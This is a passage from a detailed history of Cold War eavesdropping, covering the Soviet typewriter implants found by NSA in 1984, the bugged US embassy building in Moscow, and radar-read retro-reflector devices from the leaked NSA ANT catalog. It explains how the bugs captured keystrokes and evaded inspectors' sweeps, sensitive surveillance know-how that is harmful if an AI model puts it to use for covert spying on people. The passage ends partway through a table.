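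Faurer did not want to take the plan to the State Department, whose security NSA had criticized for years, and he thought the CIA would mishandle it. NSA instead took it to Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, who said the president should hear about it immediately. Ronald Reagan approved the project in February 1984. The White House at first allowed NSA to tell only the secretary of state and the CIA director. NSA's liaison officer had to plead for permission to tell Lawrence Eagleburger, by then a senior State Department official, in case NSA needed help getting the department to cooperate.

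### Ten tons of equipment

Deeley gave his staff 100 days to replace almost everything in the embassy that plugged into a wall, including teletypes, printers, computers, copiers and cipher machines. The embassy had no central inventory, and its wiring diagrams often did not match the equipment. NSA could not send a team to count everything without alerting the Soviets, so it sent communications staff to collect the information quietly.

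NSA and other agencies already had about 60 percent of the replacement equipment, and NSA bought the rest, but it could not find enough IBM Selectric typewriters. The embassy used about 250, and IBM's factory in Kentucky could spare only 50, which NSA set aside for the most sensitive offices. The typewriters were an afterthought. According to NSA's in-house history, the official in charge of the swap later said, "I had no targeting against typewriters." He would have sent the shipment without them if they had arrived late.

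The Soviets might tamper with the new equipment on its way to Moscow, so NSA took it apart and X-rayed it before shipping. This gave inspectors a record to compare with when an item came back. NSA also coated some components with a material that would show tampering and sealed equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy. The staples in the burlap around the crates had microscopic markings, and light sensors recorded when anybody opened a trailer door.

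The equipment left in May 1984. It went by military aircraft to Frankfurt, where Americans guarded it in a warehouse, and then in stages to Moscow on Lufthansa planes. NSA's *Learning from the Enemy*, an earlier classified edition of Maneki's history, explains that the embassy's attic could not hold all the equipment at once because a fire had weakened the attic in 1978. The Soviets had little reason to be suspicious of the deliveries, because the embassy's outdoor hoist froze every winter, so large shipments normally came in spring.

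Ambassador Arthur Hartman learned of the project from a handwritten note that the NSA team brought. He told his staff that they were getting a communications upgrade. After the first day, the Soviets cut power to the elevator, supposedly for maintenance, so the team had to carry heavy teletypes up and down narrow stairs. The team brought in about ten tons of equipment and took out eleven. Some of those involved thought the extra weight was sensitive trash that the NSA also wanted to examine.

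### The X-ray on July 23

About 25 people searched the equipment at NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, many of them working in trailers six days a week. They X-rayed each item and compared the images with X-rays of a normal one. Deeley offered $5,000 to whoever found a bug. The searchers began with the cipher machines and other equipment from the communications center, where many of them expected to find a bug, but for two months they found nothing.

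On the evening of July 23, a technician named Michael Arneson was working alone on the typewriters when he noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a Selectric. Film was scarce, and a colleague had been discouraging people from using so much, but Arneson X-rayed the whole machine and saw a dense cluster of circuits near the keyboard.

Arneson's colleagues argued the next morning about whether he had found a bug, because some typewriters had electronic memory, which could account for the extra circuits. So many of the circuits were inside a metal bar running the length of the machine that his colleagues decided he probably had, and he got the $5,000.

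Maneki reports that 6 of the 44 typewriters in the first shipment contained implants, although NSA's in-house history gives the number as 10. NSA then trained inspectors from other agencies, who by Maneki's count found seven more in Moscow and three in Leningrad. If the embassy had 250 typewriters, about 14 percent of those in the first shipment had implants, compared with 3 percent of the rest. The first shipment came from the most sensitive offices, so the Soviets evidently did better than chance at choosing their targets.

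The delivery dates below come from Maneki, and the number of machines in each Leningrad delivery comes from Crypto Museum.

| Delivered | Location | Typewriters | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Moscow | 1 | Batteries |
| April 1977 | Moscow | 2 | Batteries |
| April 1977 | Leningrad | 2 | Batteries |
| November 1977 | Moscow | 1 | Mains |
| February 1982 | Moscow | 5 | Mains |
| March 1982 | Leningrad | 1 | Batteries |
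| January 1984 | Moscow | 4 | Mains |

Sixteen bugged typewriters is a minimum, because inspectors could examine only the machines still in use in 1984. They would have missed any bugged machine the embassy had thrown out or sold before then.

### How the implant read the keys

Most typewriters of the time had a separate metal arm for each letter. The Selectric instead had a ball about the size of a golf ball, with 88 characters in four rows of 22. One half held lower-case letters, digits and some punctuation, and the other held capitals and other symbols. When the typist pressed a key, the ball tilted to the correct row, turned to the correct character and struck the ribbon. The shift key turned the ball halfway around to bring the other half to the front.

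Leaving shift aside, the ball had 4 possible tilts and 11 possible rotations, which gave

4 × 11 = 44 positions

The machine set the ball's position with six small metal arms, which Maneki calls bails. Two controlled the tilt and four the rotation. Of the rotation arms, one turned the ball one step and two turned it two steps each, all in the same direction, while the fourth turned it five steps the other way. Together, they could move the ball up to five steps in either direction or leave it where it was. Each key moved its own combination of the six arms, so the typewriter was already converting every keystroke into a six-bit code.

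The Soviets only had to read this code. They replaced the six arms with copies made of nonmagnetic metal, each with a strong magnet in its tip. They replaced an aluminum support bar under the keyboard with a hollow one containing the electronics. Six magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, sat inside the bar, each in line with one magnet. The fields passed through the aluminum, so when an arm moved, its magnetometer detected the change.

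Magnetic fields weaken quickly with distance, but the implant's sensors were right next to the magnets, and its radio transmitter sent the information to the eavesdroppers.

The bar looked like a single piece of metal, and the NSA engineers who studied it found it hard to open. Crypto Museum believes that even a trained IBM repairman could not have told it from the original. The bar's custom-made circuits were advanced for the time and included a type of memory the NSA engineers had never seen.

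### Sixteen codes for 88 characters

Before sending a character, the implant reduced it from six bits to four. Four bits allow only

2⁴ = 16 code words

for the ball's 88 characters, an average of 5.5 characters each. Because a capital and its lower-case letter moved the six arms in the same way, the implant had only 44 positions to distinguish, but this still left almost three for each code word.

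Maneki does not explain how the Soviets divided the characters among the code words. Crypto Museum suggests that each of the nine most common letters had its own code word, while the other 17 letters shared six more. The remaining code word could have stood for punctuation. Those nine letters make up about 70 percent of ordinary English, so under this scheme an analyst could have read most letters without ambiguity.

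Suppose that B, K and M shared one code word, L, P and X another, and D, J and V a third. An analyst who received the code for "ambassador" would have three choices for each of M, B and D:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible spellings

If only one of the letter combinations that fit a code is an English word, an analyst can choose that one. But the code for "bill" would also fit "kill" and "mill", so the analyst would need the rest of the sentence to choose among them. NSA's analysts used the same kind of reasoning to work out how the Soviets had probably recovered the text.

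Probability would have helped much less with names, dates and amounts of money. A digit is usually hard to predict from the word before it, so if several digits shared a code word, an analyst might have been unable to tell them apart.

The implant could not detect some keystrokes. It registered a character only when at least one of the six arms moved, and none of them moved for the space bar, shift, tab or backspace. They didn't move for the hyphen either, because it was at the ball's resting position. Crypto Museum shows that even if a listener received all six bits, "(room A-23)" would come out as "8rooma239", because the brackets shared keys with 8 and 9. The listener might therefore have read the room number as A239. When a typist backspaced to correct a mistake, the listener would have received both the wrong letter and the right one.

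### Storing the text and sending it in bursts

The implant did not transmit each character at once. It stored up to eight and then sent them together, so a full store held

8 characters × 4 bits = 32 bits

A typist working at 60 words a minute makes about five keystrokes a second. Roughly one in six is a space, which the implant could not register, so the remaining 4.2 or so keystrokes a second would fill the store about every 1.9 seconds. The transmission speed is not public, but at 10,000 bits a second, each burst would have lasted 3.2 milliseconds and the transmitter would have been off more than 99.8 percent of the time. A page with 1,500 visible characters would have required 188 bursts, totaling 0.6 seconds of transmission.

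The implants transmitted their bursts near 30, 60 or 90 megahertz. In some versions, a special screw connected the implant to the typewriter's moving parts, which served as an antenna, though a poor one. At 60 megahertz the wavelength is five meters, so an efficient half-wavelength antenna would be 2.5 meters long, several times the width of a typewriter. The heavy aluminum frame would also have blocked some of the signal. Crypto Museum therefore thinks the Soviets must have been listening from very close by, at least to the early versions, or had another antenna in the building.

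### Five generations

NSA identified five versions of the implant. Three ran on batteries of eight, nine or ten cells. Crypto Museum describes these as mercury cells, which produce about 1.35 volts each, so the batteries would have supplied between 10.8 and 13.5 volts. The other two drew power from the mains and sent a signal that showed the listeners whether the typewriter was on.

Batteries made the implant independent of the typewriter's wiring, but they eventually ran down. Later battery versions had a test point under a screw at the end of the bar, so a technician could check the voltage without opening the implant. This would have been useful before delivery, and also later if somebody could get to the typewriter.

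The battery dates also raise the possibility that someone replaced a typewriter's batteries inside an American building. NSA's in-house history gives the dates as 1976 and 1979, but all the known battery-powered machines except one had arrived by April 1977. The 1979 batteries may have come from that exception, which reached Leningrad in 1982. If they came from an earlier machine, somebody must have replaced its original batteries after it arrived.

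The mains versions did not have this problem, but some of them needed a modified power switch, which led Arneson to the first implant. A battery machine would have had a normal switch, so he might have had no reason to X-ray the rest of it.

### Why the sweeps found nothing

The Soviets had used the implants for almost eight years by the time Arneson found one. American inspectors had swept the embassy for bugs during that time, but much of their equipment dated from the 1950s, and the Soviets had designed the implant to defeat it.

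The main tool was the spectrum analyzer, a receiver that sweeps through a range of frequencies and displays the strength of any signal it finds. Older models had no memory, so a short burst disappeared from the screen before the operator could recognize it. Suppose an analyzer swept from 0 to 100 megahertz once a second, viewing a band 100 kilohertz wide at any moment. It would spend a thousandth of a second on each frequency. If the implant sent a 3.2-millisecond burst every 1.9 seconds, the analyzer would catch part of one in about 1 of every 450 sweeps. Even if somebody typed without stopping, the operator would see a flicker only every seven or eight minutes.

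The Soviets put the implants' signals close to those of television stations, a technique NSA called "snuggling". On an analyzer's screen, a weak burst next to a strong broadcast looked like part of the broadcast, so an operator who noticed it would probably have ignored it.

Inspectors also used nonlinear detectors, which can find electronics even when they are switched off. The detector sends out a radio signal at one frequency. Transistors and diodes hit by the signal produce harmonics at two or three times that frequency, which the detector picks up. The Soviets added filters to the implant to block the harmonics. Maneki takes this as a sign that they knew which instruments the Americans were using.

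The Soviets could also turn the implants off by radio while inspectors were in the building. A newer analyzer that added up the energy it received over time might have detected their bursts, but only if it was tuned to the right frequencies while the implant was on and someone was typing.

Inspectors could have avoided all these difficulties by X-raying the whole typewriter. In 1978, a technician X-rayed some of the embassy's typewriters, but he assumed that any bug would draw power from the mains, so he examined only the switch, the motor and its starting capacitor, and found nothing.

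Maneki explains that the implants of that time ran on batteries, so the Soviets had not altered those parts. But by her dates, the implant in one of the four known bugged typewriters in Moscow was already drawing power from the mains. The technician may not have examined that typewriter, or may have failed to recognize the change.

### The antenna in the chimney

The same year, Americans found a large antenna in a chimney in the embassy's south wing. CBS News' *Electronic Spy Operation* (1985) reported that it turned up in the cleanup after the fire. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Spy in Moscow Station* (2019), a review of Haseltine's book about the NSA engineer Charles Gandy, describes the chimney as a fake. US intelligence agencies could not work out what the antenna was for.

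The antenna's dimensions suited 60 and 90 megahertz, two of the three frequencies the implants used. Crypto Museum suggests that the antenna picked up weak signals from the early implants and relayed them to a listening post outside. The matching frequencies make this likely, although nobody has published a test of the antenna with one of the typewriters.

The antenna therefore showed which frequencies to monitor six years before the Americans found an implant. A receiver that stayed on 60 or 90 megahertz would have had a much better chance of catching a short burst than an analyzer that kept sweeping across frequencies. But the Soviets may have known that the Americans had found the antenna, and if so, could have turned the implants off.

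None of the known bugged typewriters arrived between November 1977 and February 1982. The Soviets may have paused after they lost the antenna, or needed the time to develop an implant that could reach the listening post without it. There may also have been no pause, if the embassy had already thrown out bugged typewriters that arrived in those years.

### Reaching the typewriters

The Soviets probably installed the implants before the typewriters reached the Americans. Maneki, citing an FBI report, thinks they most likely did so while Soviet customs officials had the machines. NSA's in-house history suggests that they did the work in Moscow or perhaps Poland. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed about half an hour per typewriter, or eight hours for all 16. There was no indication that any American had helped.

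American rules required couriers to accompany equipment for classified work, but some of the typewriters went by ordinary freight with office furniture. According to NSA's in-house history, the Soviets could easily pick out the ones that would handle secrets because they had protective TEMPEST modifications.

The Soviet government was more careful with its own typewriters. It did not allow its staff to use electric models for classified work. It sent manual typewriters for that work to its embassies only in diplomatic pouches, and staff had to keep them in sealed containers when not in use. Maneki counts these rules among the signs the State Department should have taken more seriously.

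### What the Soviets learned

The FBI tried to find out when each bugged typewriter had arrived at its post, where it had stood and who had used it, but failed because the State Department routinely destroyed such records every two years. Diplomats also changed posts about every two years, so few people could remember what had happened to a particular machine.

According to NSA's in-house history, users of the bugged typewriters included the deputy chief of mission's office and the human rights officer in Moscow, and the consul general in Leningrad. Another bugged typewriter was in the agricultural attaché's office. The history says this one produced some of the best information but does not explain how NSA knew.

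The dates give a rough upper limit on how much the Soviets could have collected. If every implant worked from delivery until July 1984, the 16 machines were in use for a combined 60 years or so. At only one page per machine per working day, typists would have produced about 15,000 pages. The Soviets could have received far fewer, because some batteries must have run down and the Soviets sometimes turned the implants off.

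A State Department team completed its own damage assessment in July 1985. NSA's history *Learning from the Enemy* cites it in a note, but the agency blacked out the accompanying passage before release. Maneki's description of the implants as a "lucrative source of information" is plausible but hard to check without that assessment.

### Disclosure and new precautions

CBS News broke the story on March 25, 1985. It correctly reported that the Soviets had bugged about a dozen typewriters and that a friendly government had warned the Americans. It also reported that antennas in the embassy walls had picked up the signals, but Crypto Museum considers this unlikely because inspectors had searched the building thoroughly. The CIA's director, William Casey, was furious about the leak and demanded a list of everyone NSA had told, but he dropped the matter because there were too many names.

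Other journalists guessed at how the bug worked. The implant did not use sound or timing, but an expert told *Discover* magazine that a microphone in the room could have recorded the time the ball took to reach each letter. This was reasonable, since NSA itself had recovered text from the sound of office machines.

According to NSA's in-house history, Ambassador Hartman was reluctant to accept the discovery, and the State Department did little until the press reported it. In November 1985 the department created a bureau for diplomatic security, and in 1988 it opened a facility to inspect and package all equipment for handling plaintext before sending it abroad. Gunman also strengthened NSA's case against the new embassy in Moscow, which Soviet workers were helping to build.

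NSA expanded its work on seals and packaging that would reveal tampering, and it began to train the people who used them. One of its chemists had seen the need for training in the spring of 1984, when she visited a Navy ship and asked where the crew kept its cipher keys. The officer in charge had taken all the keys out of their tamper-proof canister at once, which defeated its purpose, and he told her that the plastic bags it came in were great for storing fish bait.

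Diplomats in Moscow became wary of their own office equipment. Jack Matlock, the ambassador in the late 1980s, refused to use an electric typewriter for his messages and drafted them by hand.

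## The bugged new embassy building in Moscow, 1979 to 2000

On August 17, 1985, American officials ordered a Soviet contractor to stop work on the new US embassy office building in Moscow. Soviet workers had built listening devices into its columns, beams and floors. The building, about 65 percent complete, stood empty for more than a decade while officials and members of Congress argued over what to do with it. It opened in May 2000, after American workers replaced its top floors.

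The Americans could not ship the embassy home and X-ray it, as they had with the bugged typewriters. Many of the devices were inside the parts that held the building up.

### How Soviet factories came to make the structure

In 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange land for new embassies on 85-year leases. The Americans got ten acres behind their old embassy in Moscow, and the Soviets got twelve on Mount Alto, a hill in Washington. They took three more years to agree on who would build the embassies. According to U.S. Embassy Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the Soviets wanted a local contractor to control all the work, as at other embassies in Moscow, and the Americans proposed dividing the work into two stages.

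The two sides signed an agreement along those lines on December 4, 1972. Walter Stoessel, who later protested the microwave beams as ambassador, signed for the United States. The United Nations (1973) published the text in its treaty series. In the first stage, local firms would use local materials to build the foundations, frame, floors, walls and roof slab, including any pipes and conduits inside the walls. In the second, each country could choose its own workers and materials for windows, equipment and interior finishing. Each country could supervise construction at any time "on the sites allotted to them", but the agreement gave neither side the right to inspect the other's factories.

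Representative Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, called the use of Soviet labor and materials a "fatal error". His *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (1990) lists the State Department's reasons for accepting it. Soviet workers might cost less, and the Soviets had built all the other foreign embassies in Moscow. The department also feared that if Americans built the embassy, the Soviets would claim the right to bring their own workers to Washington, where they might spy.

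The Soviet contractor made most of the concrete parts off site. Workers in a precasting plant pour concrete into a mold around steel reinforcing bars, let it harden, and ship the finished column or floor plank. When builders pour concrete on site instead, an inspector can look at the bars before the concrete covers them.

Accounts differ on who agreed to precasting and when. According to the Los Angeles Times editorial *The Great Gaffe*, the Soviets proposed prefabricated parts in 1972 and the White House accepted. According to a *Newsweek* article reposted by Advanced Electronic Security Company, the contractor insisted on them once construction began in 1979. The 1972 text favors the second account because it does not mention precasting, though it does refer to each country's customary building methods, and precasting was common in the Soviet Union. But the text also let each country decide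 which materials were acceptable, and the Soviets used it to allow only concrete poured on site in Washington. The Americans could probably have demanded the same in Moscow, but this would have delayed construction.

The comparison below comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987).

| | Soviet embassy in Washington | US embassy in Moscow |
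|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Poured on site | Precast off site, with no US supervision |
| Supervision | About 30 people for 100 workers | 20 to 30 people for 600 to 800 workers |
| Floor plans | Rooms marked only as office space | Nearly all offices identified by name |
| Materials | Checked before use, even if work had to stop | Less exacting checks, to keep up the pace |
| Site cameras | Inside and outside the buildings | Soon disabled by "mishaps" |

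The Soviets had about one person watching every three workers, while the Americans had one for every 20 to 40. Hyde says the construction contract allowed only nine American supervisors on site. They may have been separate from the Navy construction troops the committee counted. More guards would have made it harder to plant devices at the site, but they could not have seen inside a finished beam.

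### The warnings before 1985

American officials knew about the bugging long before they stopped it. Robert Lamb, an assistant secretary of state, told a House subcommittee that the United States had known about it since 1979, according to a news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. The American construction staff had passed on information about bugs that were arriving.

In 1980, the KGB defector Victor Sheymov told the Americans to stop construction. He said the KGB planned to put devices in the concrete and steel, and to dig a tunnel to the foundations to send more devices up through the building later. It would then plant others in furniture and equipment. Sheymov did not describe these warnings publicly until 1990, after newspapers had reported much of what inspectors found, so his public account cannot show how specific the original warnings were. Hyde says American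 intelligence obtained the first independent confirmation in 1982.

Construction continued for another three years, largely because American intelligence agencies believed they could find and disable whatever the Soviets planted. State Department officials also wanted to avoid a diplomatic dispute and get their new offices. The plan to disable the devices afterward might have worked for microphones behind plaster, but it required being able to reach them.

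### What the inspectors found

After the Soviet workers left, American teams searched the building around the clock. They worked in silence in case some of the bugs were active, and often in the cold and dark because the building had no reliable heat or power. The Senate committee concluded that the teams had uncovered a "truly massive" effort to bug the building, but it kept the details classified, so most of what has been published about them comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

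The fullest list is in Gertz (1987), in *Soviets' elaborate bug network makes embassy 'listening device'*, a *Washington Times* article. His sources described:

- coaxial cables, of the kind that carry video, inside precast columns
- microphones throughout the floor planks
- listening devices wired inside some of the bricks
- about 500 metal frames that held bricks to the outside walls, electrically connected to one another
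- steel beams that could pick up conversations and the vibrations of code machines

Gertz's sources got some basic facts wrong. They dated the removal of the Soviet workers to 1982 instead of 1985, and they said the typewriter bugs recorded the noise of characters hitting paper, when the implants sensed magnets on moving arms. The sources are more credible on what objects inspectors found than on how those objects worked.

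Workers had also left loose diodes, wrenches and pipes in the concrete, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012). Metal junk confuses metal detectors, and the diodes gave false alarms on the inspectors' nonlinear detectors. If there were 50 loose diodes for every working device, 50 of every 51 holes the inspectors made would turn up only a loose diode, and each hole would damage the structure a little more.

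The Los Angeles Times' *Tiny U.S. Embassy 'Bugs' Called Decoys for Big Ones* quoted intelligence sources who said the small bugs were all decoys for whole precast sections that worked as transmitters. They said American agencies had known this for about two years. Gertz's sources, however, had treated small bugs removed in late 1986 as the first hard evidence of the system. The two groups may have been making competing guesses about the same objects.

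The *Los Angeles Times* sources also said some devices would switch on only after a year or two. A search for radio signals before the embassy moved in would have missed them.

### How the parts might have worked together

One of Gertz's officials thought the columns and beams formed a single system connecting floors and rooms. He said it would intercept conversations as well as "electronic emanations" from office machines. Sensors in the floors could have picked up sound, vibration or stray signals, and cables in the columns could have carried the results down to the foundations or to a transmitter.

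A listening beam is physically plausible. Machine noise had proved hard to record from outside a room because walls block sound in the air, but a printer standing on a concrete floor shakes the floor directly. Footsteps and elevators also shake the floor. The official claimed the Soviets had designed the beams to ignore this interference but did not explain how.

Inspectors also reportedly found reinforcing bars that the Soviets had altered to work as transmitters. A bar makes an efficient antenna when it is half a wavelength long. In concrete, this happens at a frequency of

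f = c / (2L√ε)

where c is the speed of light, L is the length of the bar and ε is the concrete's relative permittivity, which measures how much the material slows a radio wave. For a three-meter bar and a permittivity of 6, f is about 20 megahertz. A bar that long would have been a much better antenna than a typewriter frame. Ordinary reinforcing bars touch one another, however, so the Soviets would have had to insulate the bar from its neighbors or use the whole connected frame as an antenna.

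Another object, which inspectors called "batwing", was a power source shaped like a bow tie. Some wide-band antennas have this shape, so the batwing might have collected energy from a radio beam, as the CIA's Easy Chair bugs did. No published account explains how it worked.

James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary and CIA director, spent five months reviewing the building for the State Department. He concluded that the Americans did "not yet understand either the technology or the underlying strategy", as quoted by Hyde. He told a Senate committee in June 1987 that the Soviets had been ahead of the United States in some areas. He blamed the Americans for allowing off-site casting, which gave the Soviets "too much temptation for them to resist".

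The public record does not show how the system transmitted information, or whether a complete system ever worked. Embassy staff had not yet moved into the offices, so the Soviets had not been able to use the system against them.

### Why nobody could take the devices out

An inspector can unscrew a wall socket to remove a microphone, but to reach one in the middle of a column he has to break concrete that may be holding up several floors. *Embassy Moscow* (Hyde, 1990), Hyde's second statement on the embassy, reported that inspectors had already removed so much material that engineers worried about the building's structural integrity.

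The building was otherwise repairable. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report to Congress on the Structural Assessment of the New U.S. Embassy* (1987) found the materials generally good and estimated that fixing the structural defects would cost about $1.5 million if the building were in Washington.

Imaging helps less with concrete than with typewriters. About six centimeters of concrete halves the intensity of gamma rays from cobalt-60, a common industrial source, so the fraction that passes through t centimeters is roughly

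(1/2)^(t/6)

A floor plank 18 centimeters thick lets through an eighth of the rays, and a column 60 centimeters thick lets through only about a thousandth. Steel bars cast shadows that can hide a device or look like one. Gertz's sources said special imaging equipment had found the first devices in 1982, so the method was useful. But an image cannot prove that an altered bar is harmless.

The best time to inspect a concrete part is before and during the pour, when the reinforcing bars and everything attached to them are visible. The inspector also has to guard the part until builders install it, or somebody could swap it for another. Pouring concrete on site makes both jobs easier.

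Some American bugs got into Soviet buildings despite Soviet caution. *Cold War Bugging of Soviet Facilities* (Schneier, 2022) discusses photographs of these devices in concrete bricks, window frames, wooden beams and a building's foundation.

### Demolition, shielding or new floors

In April 1987, the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 15 to 0 to recommend demolishing the building, The Christian Science Monitor's *SPYING. Panel* reported. Experts had said they would need two to five years just to find out whether they could neutralize the devices.

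One way to neutralize the bugs was to build shielded rooms inside the new building. The old embassy already had a boxlike secure room, which Secretary of State George Shultz remembered as claustrophobic. A secure room in the new building would have needed the usual shielding and filters, and would also have had to keep vibrations from reaching the bugged floor. Hyde doubted that staff could confine every sensitive remark to these rooms, and pointed out that the KGB could use gossip about office quarrels to choose whom to recruit.

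In June 1987, Schlesinger proposed a compromise in which the United States would keep the lower five floors for unclassified work, rebuild the top three and add a six-story annex for the most sensitive work. President Reagan instead chose demolition in October 1988. The Bush administration studied the question again and reached the same decision in December 1989.

Hyde gave these estimates in 1990:

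| Remedy | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Replace the top three floors | $202 million |
| Replace the top five floors | $225 million |
| Demolish and rebuild on the same foundation | $270 million |
| Finish the building and add a secure annex | $320 million to $350 million |

Demolition alone would cost about $10 million, because workers could not use explosives so close to the embassy's new housing. Taking the building apart slowly would at least let engineers study the devices, and Hyde thought the results could help other countries whose embassies the Soviets had built in the same way. Some critics objected that the old foundation might be bugged too.

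Congress refused to fund the rebuilding for 1991. According to GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), a fact sheet by Congress's auditors, inflation and delays had already added about $13 million to the $270 million estimate. In March 1991, the State Department asked instead to remove the top floor and build three secure ones above the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Three New Stories for U.S. Embassy in Moscow Urged* (1991) reported that Ivan Selin, the official who presented the plan, called it the "top hat". By May, a House committee had backed a version with four new floors.

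### The plans that Bakatin handed over

The Soviets had denied for years that they bugged the embassy. In December 1991, the KGB's chairman, Vadim Bakatin, invited the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, to his office. Bakatin took a thick file and a case of electronic devices from his safe and said they were the plans for the bugging and the instruments the KGB had used. He wanted Strauss to give them to the US government, with "no strings attached".

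Bakatin said he hoped the Americans would now finish the building and move in. His government also had a practical interest in this, because the 1972 agreement required both countries to occupy their new embassy offices at the same time, and the United States was keeping the Soviets out of theirs on Mount Alto. Bakatin had discussed the handover with Mikhail Gorbachev and other leaders, but Soviet hardliners accused him of treason.

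Strauss thought Bakatin was sincere but told him that if the Americans used the building, people would believe the KGB had disclosed only three quarters of the bugs.

The Americans could have tested the plans against devices they had already found. If the KGB had left out a quarter of the devices at random, the chance that ten known ones would all appear in the plans would be

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percent. But the KGB could have left out only the best-hidden devices, which the inspectors were least likely to have found, and the plans would then have passed the test. No public account compares the plans with what inspectors found. The Americans went ahead with new upper floors anyway.

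### What the Americans built

In June 1992, Russia agreed to let Americans complete the building with American materials and an American design. Congress provided $240 million over two years and approved the final plan in October 1994. The architects, Hellmuth, Obata & Kassebaum, and the builders, a joint venture of Zachry, Parsons and Sundt, held top-secret clearances. Armed American guards escorted materials and furniture into Russia from Finland.

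Demolition began in January 1997. Workers took the building down to the sixth-floor slab, then added four floors and a penthouse for sensitive work. The fifth floor became a transition to the secure area, and the floors below it were used for public business. The Soviet-built lower structure stayed in place, so the Americans relied on keeping secrets away from any devices still in it.

The State Department declared the building ready for use on May 5, 2000. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* puts the total cost at more than $370 million. That figure seems to include the housing and other buildings in the complex, because GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987) reported that the department had spent about $137 million on the project by March 1987, and adding the later $240 million gives about $377 million. The department had originally expected the whole complex to cost $75 million to $100 million,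 according to GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987).

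## Radar-read devices in the NSA catalog, 2007 to 2009

In 2008 and 2009, an internal NSA catalog included four small devices, costing $30 each, that an operator could read by aiming a radio beam at them. One went inside a monitor cable and let the operator see what was on the screen. The second picked up keystrokes, and the third picked up speech. The fourth was a beacon that helped operators find planted monitor devices.

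The German magazine Der Spiegel published the catalog on December 29, 2013. In *Catalog Advertises NSA Toolbox*, Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker (2013) presented it as evidence that the agency already had ways into many common electronic devices. It came from a technical unit called ANT, presumably short for Advanced Network Technology (Der Spiegel, *NSA’s Secret Toolbox*, 2014). ANT built tools for Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA division that breaks into hard-to-reach computers and networks. Most of the 49 pages cover tools other than radar-read devices, such as software for firewalls and routers, altered mobile phones and imitation cell towers.

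The public had heard little about retro-reflectors since Henry Cabot Lodge displayed the Great Seal bug in 1960. Peter Wright described the British copy in his 1987 memoir, although Motherboard's *Let's Play NSA! The Hackers Open-Sourcing Top Secret Spy Tools* claims that people had heard nothing.

The sheets for the radar-read equipment in NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008) are dated July 2008 or April 2009. The year 2007 comes from a line at the bottom of each sheet that cites a classification manual dated January 8, 2007. Crypto Museum's *LOUDAUTO* seems to misread that date as August 1, 2007, and treat it as the date when NSA first described the speech device. Some of the equipment must be older than its sheet, because NSA was already retiring it in 2008.

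### Reading data from a reflection

A radio beam drives a current back and forth in any wire it hits, and this current gives off waves of the same frequency, which form the reflection. A switch in the wire changes how easily the current flows, and so how strongly the wire reflects.

NSA's devices use a transistor as the switch. The keyboard device, SURLYSPAWN, works like this:

1. The device taps the wire that carries data from the keyboard to the computer. At any moment, the voltage on this wire is either high or low.
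2. A small circuit produces a square wave, which flips between on and off at a steady rate. The voltage on the data wire shifts this rate up or down.
3. The square wave opens and closes the transistor switch.
4. An operator nearby aims a steady radio beam at the computer. The reflection from the device flickers at the rate of the square wave.
5. A receiver follows the changes in the flicker rate, and the operator's equipment converts them back into keystrokes.

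The square wave helps the receiver pick out the device from everything else in the room. Desks, radiators and people all reflect the beam, usually much more strongly than a small device does. But those reflections are steady or change slowly. At 1.5 gigahertz the wavelength is 20 centimeters, so a person who walks toward the antenna at one meter a second shifts the frequency of the reflection by only

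2 × 1 / 0.2 = 10 hertz

A device that flickers much faster than this stands out clearly.

The receiver recovers the flicker by multiplying the returning signal by a copy of the outgoing beam. If the beam has frequency f and the reflection has strength A and arrives with a delay of φ, measured as an angle, the result is

A cos(2πft − φ) × cos(2πft) = ½A cos φ + ½A cos(4πft − φ)

The last term varies at twice the beam's frequency, so a filter can easily remove it, leaving ½A cos φ, which rises and falls with A and therefore carries the data. Engineers call a receiver that works this way "homodyne", and NSA uses the same word for its newer radar unit.

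When φ is 90 degrees, cos φ is zero and the signal disappears. At 1.5 gigahertz, moving the antenna 2.5 centimeters closer shortens the round trip by 5 centimeters, a quarter of a wavelength, enough to take the signal from its strongest to nothing. This probably explains why NSA's older radar unit had a knob for adjusting the phase and a second output. In standard designs, the second output comes from a copy of the beam shifted by a quarter of a cycle, so it is strongest when the first output vanishes.

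### What the devices need and how they stay quiet

A retro-reflector needs a signal to tap, a piece of wire or metal to reflect the beam, and a little power. The speech device draws about 15 microamperes at 3 volts, or 45 microwatts, and the beacon draws 20 microwatts. Both run on batteries. NSA does not explain how the other two are powered, but a keyboard cable already carries enough power to run a keyboard.

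Because the device has a battery, Crypto Museum points out, the beam can be much weaker than the one that powered the CIA's Easy Chair bugs. It only has to produce a reflection that the receiver can detect.

Like the Great Seal bug, the devices contain no radio transmitter, so when no radar beam is aimed at them they give off only faint stray signals from their circuits. Even if the speech device turned all 45 microwatts into radio waves, it would transmit less than one two-thousandth of the power of a typical 100-milliwatt Wi-Fi router, so an inspector who listens for transmissions will almost certainly miss it.

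Inspectors can still find such a device with an X-ray. A nonlinear detector might also find it, because it responds to the device's transistor, but the computer a few centimeters away contains transistors too. Inspectors can also look for the radar beam. Clive Robinson, a reader who says he once designed surveillance equipment, commented under Schneier's copy of the radar unit's sheet that an ordinary spectrum analyzer would show the beam clearly. He added that some expensive bug detectors would miss it, because their designers made them ignore steady signals that carry no sound.

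### The four planted devices

NSA includes the keyboard device, the speech device and the beacon in a family of radar-read devices it calls ANGRYNEIGHBOR. The name does not appear on the monitor device's sheet. Crypto Museum's *ANGRYNEIGHBOR* (2019) includes the radar units and processors in the family but leaves out the monitor device. The difference is only in labels, since all four devices depend on the same kind of reflection and the same radar units.

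| Name | Purpose | Stated figures | Status | Unit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGEMASTER | Reads a monitor | Taps the red wire of a VGA cable | Operational | $30 |
| SURLYSPAWN | Reads a keyboard | Works with USB and PS/2 keyboards | Processing in development | $30 |
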